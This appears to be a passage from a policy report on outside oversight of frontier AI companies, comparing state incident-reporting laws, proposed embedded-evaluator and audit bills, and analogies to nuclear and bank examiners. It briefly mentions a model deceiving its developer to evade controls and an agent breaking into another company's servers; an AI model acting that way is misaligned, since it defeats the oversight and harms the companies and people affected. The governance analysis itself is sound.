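No US federal law gives an agency comparable powers over frontier models. The Trump administration has announced plans to test models before release, but early reports of these plans did not mention monitoring them afterwards, according to Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight*. Two states have passed laws that require frontier AI companies to report serious incidents: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act.

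| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
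| Whistleblowers | Specific protection for staff who work on serious risks | General state employment law |

California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The requirement partly covers the period before release, which the research exemption may put outside the Commission's authority.

These laws require companies to report incidents, but the company writes the reports and decides whether an event meets the definition of an incident. Three of the four parts of California's definition require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's servers and stole data might therefore fall outside the definition. Neither law gives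 officials a routine right to read logs or test a model, so they would struggle to check whether a company had reported everything it should.

Whistleblowers may reveal incidents that their company has not reported. In California, a frontier developer may not punish staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act, to the state attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it. Other employees, such as an engineer who notices a problem in the logs, rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. They may be less sure of protection if what they report is dangerous but legal.

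## Proposals for permanent examiners of frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies still decide what outsiders see and when, except for what regulators in the EU and a few American states can demand. Since late 2025, legislators, researchers and the companies have proposed regular inspections by examiners. Depending on the proposal, the examiners would work for the government, an outside firm or the company's own board.

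None of the American bills among these proposals is law yet, so the companies' current commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company has until 31 December to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and to hire an external auditor to do the same. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company that misses the date faces no penalty.

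### Government evaluators inside the company

House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and House Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. It would therefore cover models used only by a company's own staff, which may be outside the European Commission's powers. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of three serious bills but criticises its timetable. The power to order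 emergency halts would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed something similar. In September he called for companies to take in "embedded evaluators" with access like that of employees. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made such evaluators one of five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators at its own invitation, whereas an evaluator under the SAFE AI Act would have a legal right to stay even if the company wanted the arrangement to end.

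A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October relied on evaluators who visit periodically. They would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says they would have to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. On that wording, an evaluator who found a serious danger on the first day of a month-long assessment could wait until the end to report it, whereas a US inspector general has to report a flagrant problem immediately. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates criticised it.

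### Outside auditors twice a year

In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to third-party audits. The audits would occur every six months at companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). In return, the draft would override some state AI laws for three years.

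The draft has not become law. Its sponsors also led the original version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. Trahan has since revised that bill, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version. The FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act both rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that test models so that the government does not have to. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Neither bill would override stronger state laws.

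An audit every six months is frequent by the standards of government watchdogs, but AI companies move faster than government departments. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models came out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a company would release one or two models between audits, and about five during the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect. An auditor who examined only the newest model would miss some of the others.

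### Private auditing with stated levels of confidence

A paper from January 2026 sets out the most detailed design for outside auditors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private organisations, both commercial and non-profit, check AI companies' claims about safety and security using non-public information. The proposal has eight principles:

1. Cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.
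2. Examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally.
3. State how much confidence each audit provides.
4. Give auditors deep but secure access.
5. Monitor continuously, and withdraw conclusions that no longer hold.
6. Use independent experts.
7. Follow rigorous methods, and let auditors set their own criteria.
8. Report the results clearly.

For the third principle, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, the best practice as of January 2026, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the organisation. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

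If the Australian Ombudsman's 2017 Robodebt report had carried a low assurance level, readers would have known that the investigators relied on documents the departments chose to supply.

The fifth principle deals with updates, which can make an audit's findings out of date. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring software catches 90% of planted failures. If the company replaces the software, that finding lapses until someone repeats the test. Auditors would periodically examine matters that change slowly, such as management, and use automatic checks for those that change daily. They would also return after a new release or a serious incident. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. The public would get a summary or a redacted version.

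The paper argues that private auditing would avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed. Its case for private auditors over public ones deserves a close look, because some of its authors work for organisations that already assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a larger market for audits.

### Auditors who report to the board

Many large companies and public bodies have internal auditors, who examine how the organisation manages its risks and report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. Gomez and colleagues consider how an AI company could set up such a team and compare three things it could examine.

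| What auditors examine | Example | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether its safeguards block dangerous requests | Quickly | High |
| The systems around it | Whether monitoring detects misuse and staff respond | Moderately | Medium |
| Management | Who can stop a release, and whether they would | Slowly | Low |

Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, in which a chief auditor employed by the company brings in outside specialists. The team could work yearly, quarterly or continuously, and the most sensitive information could stay with its permanent members.

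An internal auditor is somewhat like a US inspector general, but does not also report to an outside body such as Congress. If an AI company's board ignores its auditor, people outside the company may never find out.

The main designs compare as follows. Entries marked "probably" are inferences from how each design would work.

| | Who pays | What the examiner may see | How often | Who receives the findings |
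|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably the government | Models before release or internal use | Permanent presence | Probably the Commerce Department |
| Great American AI Act draft | Probably the company | Probably evidence that the company follows its safety plan | Every six months | Probably the company and regulators |
| Private auditing | Usually the company | Non-public information, depending on the assurance level | At intervals, after major changes, and by automatic checks | Board and executives, sometimes regulators; summary for the public |
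| Internal audit | The company | Potentially everything, with limits on the most sensitive material | Yearly to continuously | Board |

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, traditionally at least two at each site. A resident inspector visits the control room, sits in on planning meetings, reads staff reports of faulty equipment, and watches maintenance and safety tests. The inspector also walks through parts of the plant to check the positions of valves and switches against the records. Visiting specialist teams cover subjects that the resident inspectors cannot.

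Federal regulations require the operator to give inspectors office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors cannot close a plant on their own authority, but the commission can fine the operator or order a shutdown.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid, leaking for years, had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining still held back the high-pressure cooling water. Resident inspectors had known of some signs, such as filters that kept clogging, but had not recognised how serious they were. The operator had also given the commission false information about its inspections of the lid.

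In late 2001 the commission's staff drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, but then let the plant run until February. The commission's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the operator's financial losses had largely driven that decision. A permanent watchdog thus exposed a weakness that the regulator had not reported itself.

### Examiners based in large banks

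The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones. In an ordinary week, they read the bank's internal risk reports, meet its managers and internal auditors, test samples of loans or transactions, and check whether the bank has dealt with earlier criticisms. The law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. The OCC can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it, or remove its executives. Most findings stay confidential because publishing a bank's weaknesses could make customers rush to withdraw their money.

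Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for, possibly as many as 3.5 million. Regulators fined the bank $185 million in 2016. The following year, the OCC's ombudsman's office reviewed what the examiners had known. In January 2010, the examiner in charge had learned of about 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the bank's sales incentives. The examiner raised them with the executive responsible, who replied that the bank's culture encouraged staff to complain and that the bank dealt with the complaints. The review found no record that the examiners had investigated the cause or made the bank do so.

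### Familiarity with the company

These failures illustrate the risk of capture, in which examiners come to see matters as the company does. More access would not have solved the problem at Davis-Besse and Wells Fargo, because the examiners there had access and saw warnings but were too ready to accept a reassuring explanation.

The usual remedy is to rotate examiners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally limited a posting at one plant to seven years, and the OCC rotates the heads of its large-bank teams about every five. At the pace that Gomez and colleagues cite, an AI company could release 16 models in five years, so a posting would probably need to be much shorter. But an examiner who leaves after a year takes away knowledge that a successor needs months to rebuild. A better arrangement might combine resident examiners with visiting teams, and have someone outside the company's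 offices decide when to close warnings such as the 700 unexplained complaints at Wells Fargo.

Job offers are another source of capture. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Waiting periods reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but they also make it harder to recruit people who know how the companies work.

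### Too few people who can do the work

AI companies pay skilled researchers far more than a government normally can. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is tiny and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) explains how understaffing can weaken a rule. Under the pre-release testing framework it discusses, developers could release a model if the government missed its deadline. An understaffed examiner would then check only some of the models the law was meant to cover.

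As a partial answer, the institute also points out that there are only about five frontier companies. With so few to examine, the government could do the work itself, possibly faster and more independently than a new industry of private auditors. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for the testing centre. If the centre hired 100 examiners at a full cost of $500,000 each, the remaining $50 million would pay for 125 analyses as large as METR's investigation at OpenAI, which used about $400,000 worth of computing. That is 25 a year for each company.

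Cost therefore need not rule out permanent examiners, but it may be hard to find 100 people who could recognise a misleading test result. Examiners for management and computer security are easier to find, because existing auditors have many of the skills. Private firms would face the same shortage of AI specialists, though they could offer higher salaries.

### Trade secrets and stolen models

Each additional person with access to a model's weights is someone else a thief could bribe or hack. An examiner might also reveal a training method to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Gomez and colleagues propose "clean rooms", where auditors can study material but cannot take it away, and limits on how long they have access and how much they can retrieve.

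These measures should make theft by an examiner less likely than theft by an employee with broader access. They also give the company more control over the examination. If examiners can search records only on the company's computers, its staff might be able to see what the examiners are looking for. An independent log of the examiners' requests and the company's answers would help expose any interference.

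Moving examiners between companies protects against capture but makes it harder to keep the companies' secrets. Someone who spends a year at OpenAI and then a year at Anthropic knows things about each company that the other would like to learn. Bank examiners face a similar conflict, and US law makes it a crime for them to disclose confidential information from an examination without permission. An AI law could do the same, with an exception for reporting dangers to the authorities.

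### Who pays and who chooses

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Under Anthropic's October draft, payment could not depend on the results of an evaluation. That would rule out a bonus for a clean report, but an evaluator could still fear losing next year's contract.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency both get most of their money from fees on the companies they supervise. The companies cannot choose their inspectors, negotiate the price or end the contract. Having the company pay is therefore less of a problem than letting it choose the inspector. A law could charge every frontier AI company a fixed fee and have a public body assign the auditors.

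Brundage and colleagues prefer to keep a private market for auditors but regulate it more tightly. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms that stopped companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These safeguards would help, but each AI company would still choose its auditor from the accredited firms.

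In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), campaign groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote that audits must be mandatory and independent, because companies decide how far voluntary commitments go. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the communications scholar Dave Karpf (2026) applies a similar argument to Amodei's plan. He asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slower one. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to let someone else choose the embedded evaluators, though not a reason to reject the idea.

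### Misuse of access by the government

Government evaluators inside AI companies would learn about unreleased capabilities, security weaknesses and perhaps users' conversations. A president could use this knowledge to favour one company, punish another or gain access to models for surveillance. The dismissals of inspectors general in 2025 make it harder to assume that officials could refuse to help.

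The testing centre has already moved closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in October the administration was planning to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, and that a White House official cited coordination problems. ABC News reports that the centre has also stopped publishing its research, which leaves outsiders with less evidence for judging its decisions.

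Supporters of legislation reply that the government already interferes, but under fewer rules than a law would set. The Institute for Law and AI cites the Commerce Department's decision to impose export controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, because of a vulnerability. The institute argues that, whether or not the decision was right, the government had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. A law could specify what evaluators may see, forbid other uses of the information and let the company appeal to a court.

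This is a good argument for clear powers, but it does not settle who should hold them. A body whose head the president could not easily remove would offer more protection. However, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress may be unable to limit the president's power to remove the head of a regulator that can block private companies' models. Such limits might have a better chance in court if the body only examined and reported.

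### The cost of delay

If an evaluation before release adds ten days to a 110-day development cycle, it lengthens the cycle by about 9%. Competitors in countries that don't require such evaluations would not face that delay, and users would wait longer for useful models. Requiring an evaluation before every release could also reduce safety by delaying an update that repairs a dangerous fault.

Permanent examiners could shorten the delay by starting work during training, so they would not have to learn about a new model from scratch in the last fortnight. Companies could make urgent repairs immediately, with a review afterwards. Gomez and colleagues also find that audits of management cause little friction and produce conclusions that last longer, so companies would not need to repeat every check for every release. Amodei sees some delay as an advantage because he wants companies to slow down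 while safety research catches up.

### No inspector general or ombudsman

The main proposals would have government evaluators, verification organisations, private auditors or internal auditors examine frontier AI companies. None centres on an inspector general or an ombudsman, and there is little sign of a developed plan for either.

Adding an ombudsman would let people harmed by a chatbot complain to an official who could obtain the conversation logs and investigate whether the same fault had affected others. The evaluators in the proposed bills would mostly look for catastrophic risks, so they could miss a fault that does moderate harm to thousands of people. Complaints would be less useful for harms that victims cannot recognise, as the Australian job-seeker cancellations showed.

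An inspector general would also report to a body outside the company and publish a list of recommendations the company had not yet carried out. One simple version would require a company's internal auditor to send the same report to the board and a regulator, and to publish how many recommendations remained open.

The Commerce Department's existing inspector general could check whether government evaluators followed up on warnings, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general did after Davis-Besse, so Congress would not need to create a new office to oversee the evaluators. The inspector general could read what the evaluators had written and collected, but the right of access to agency records would not extend to everything the AI companies held.
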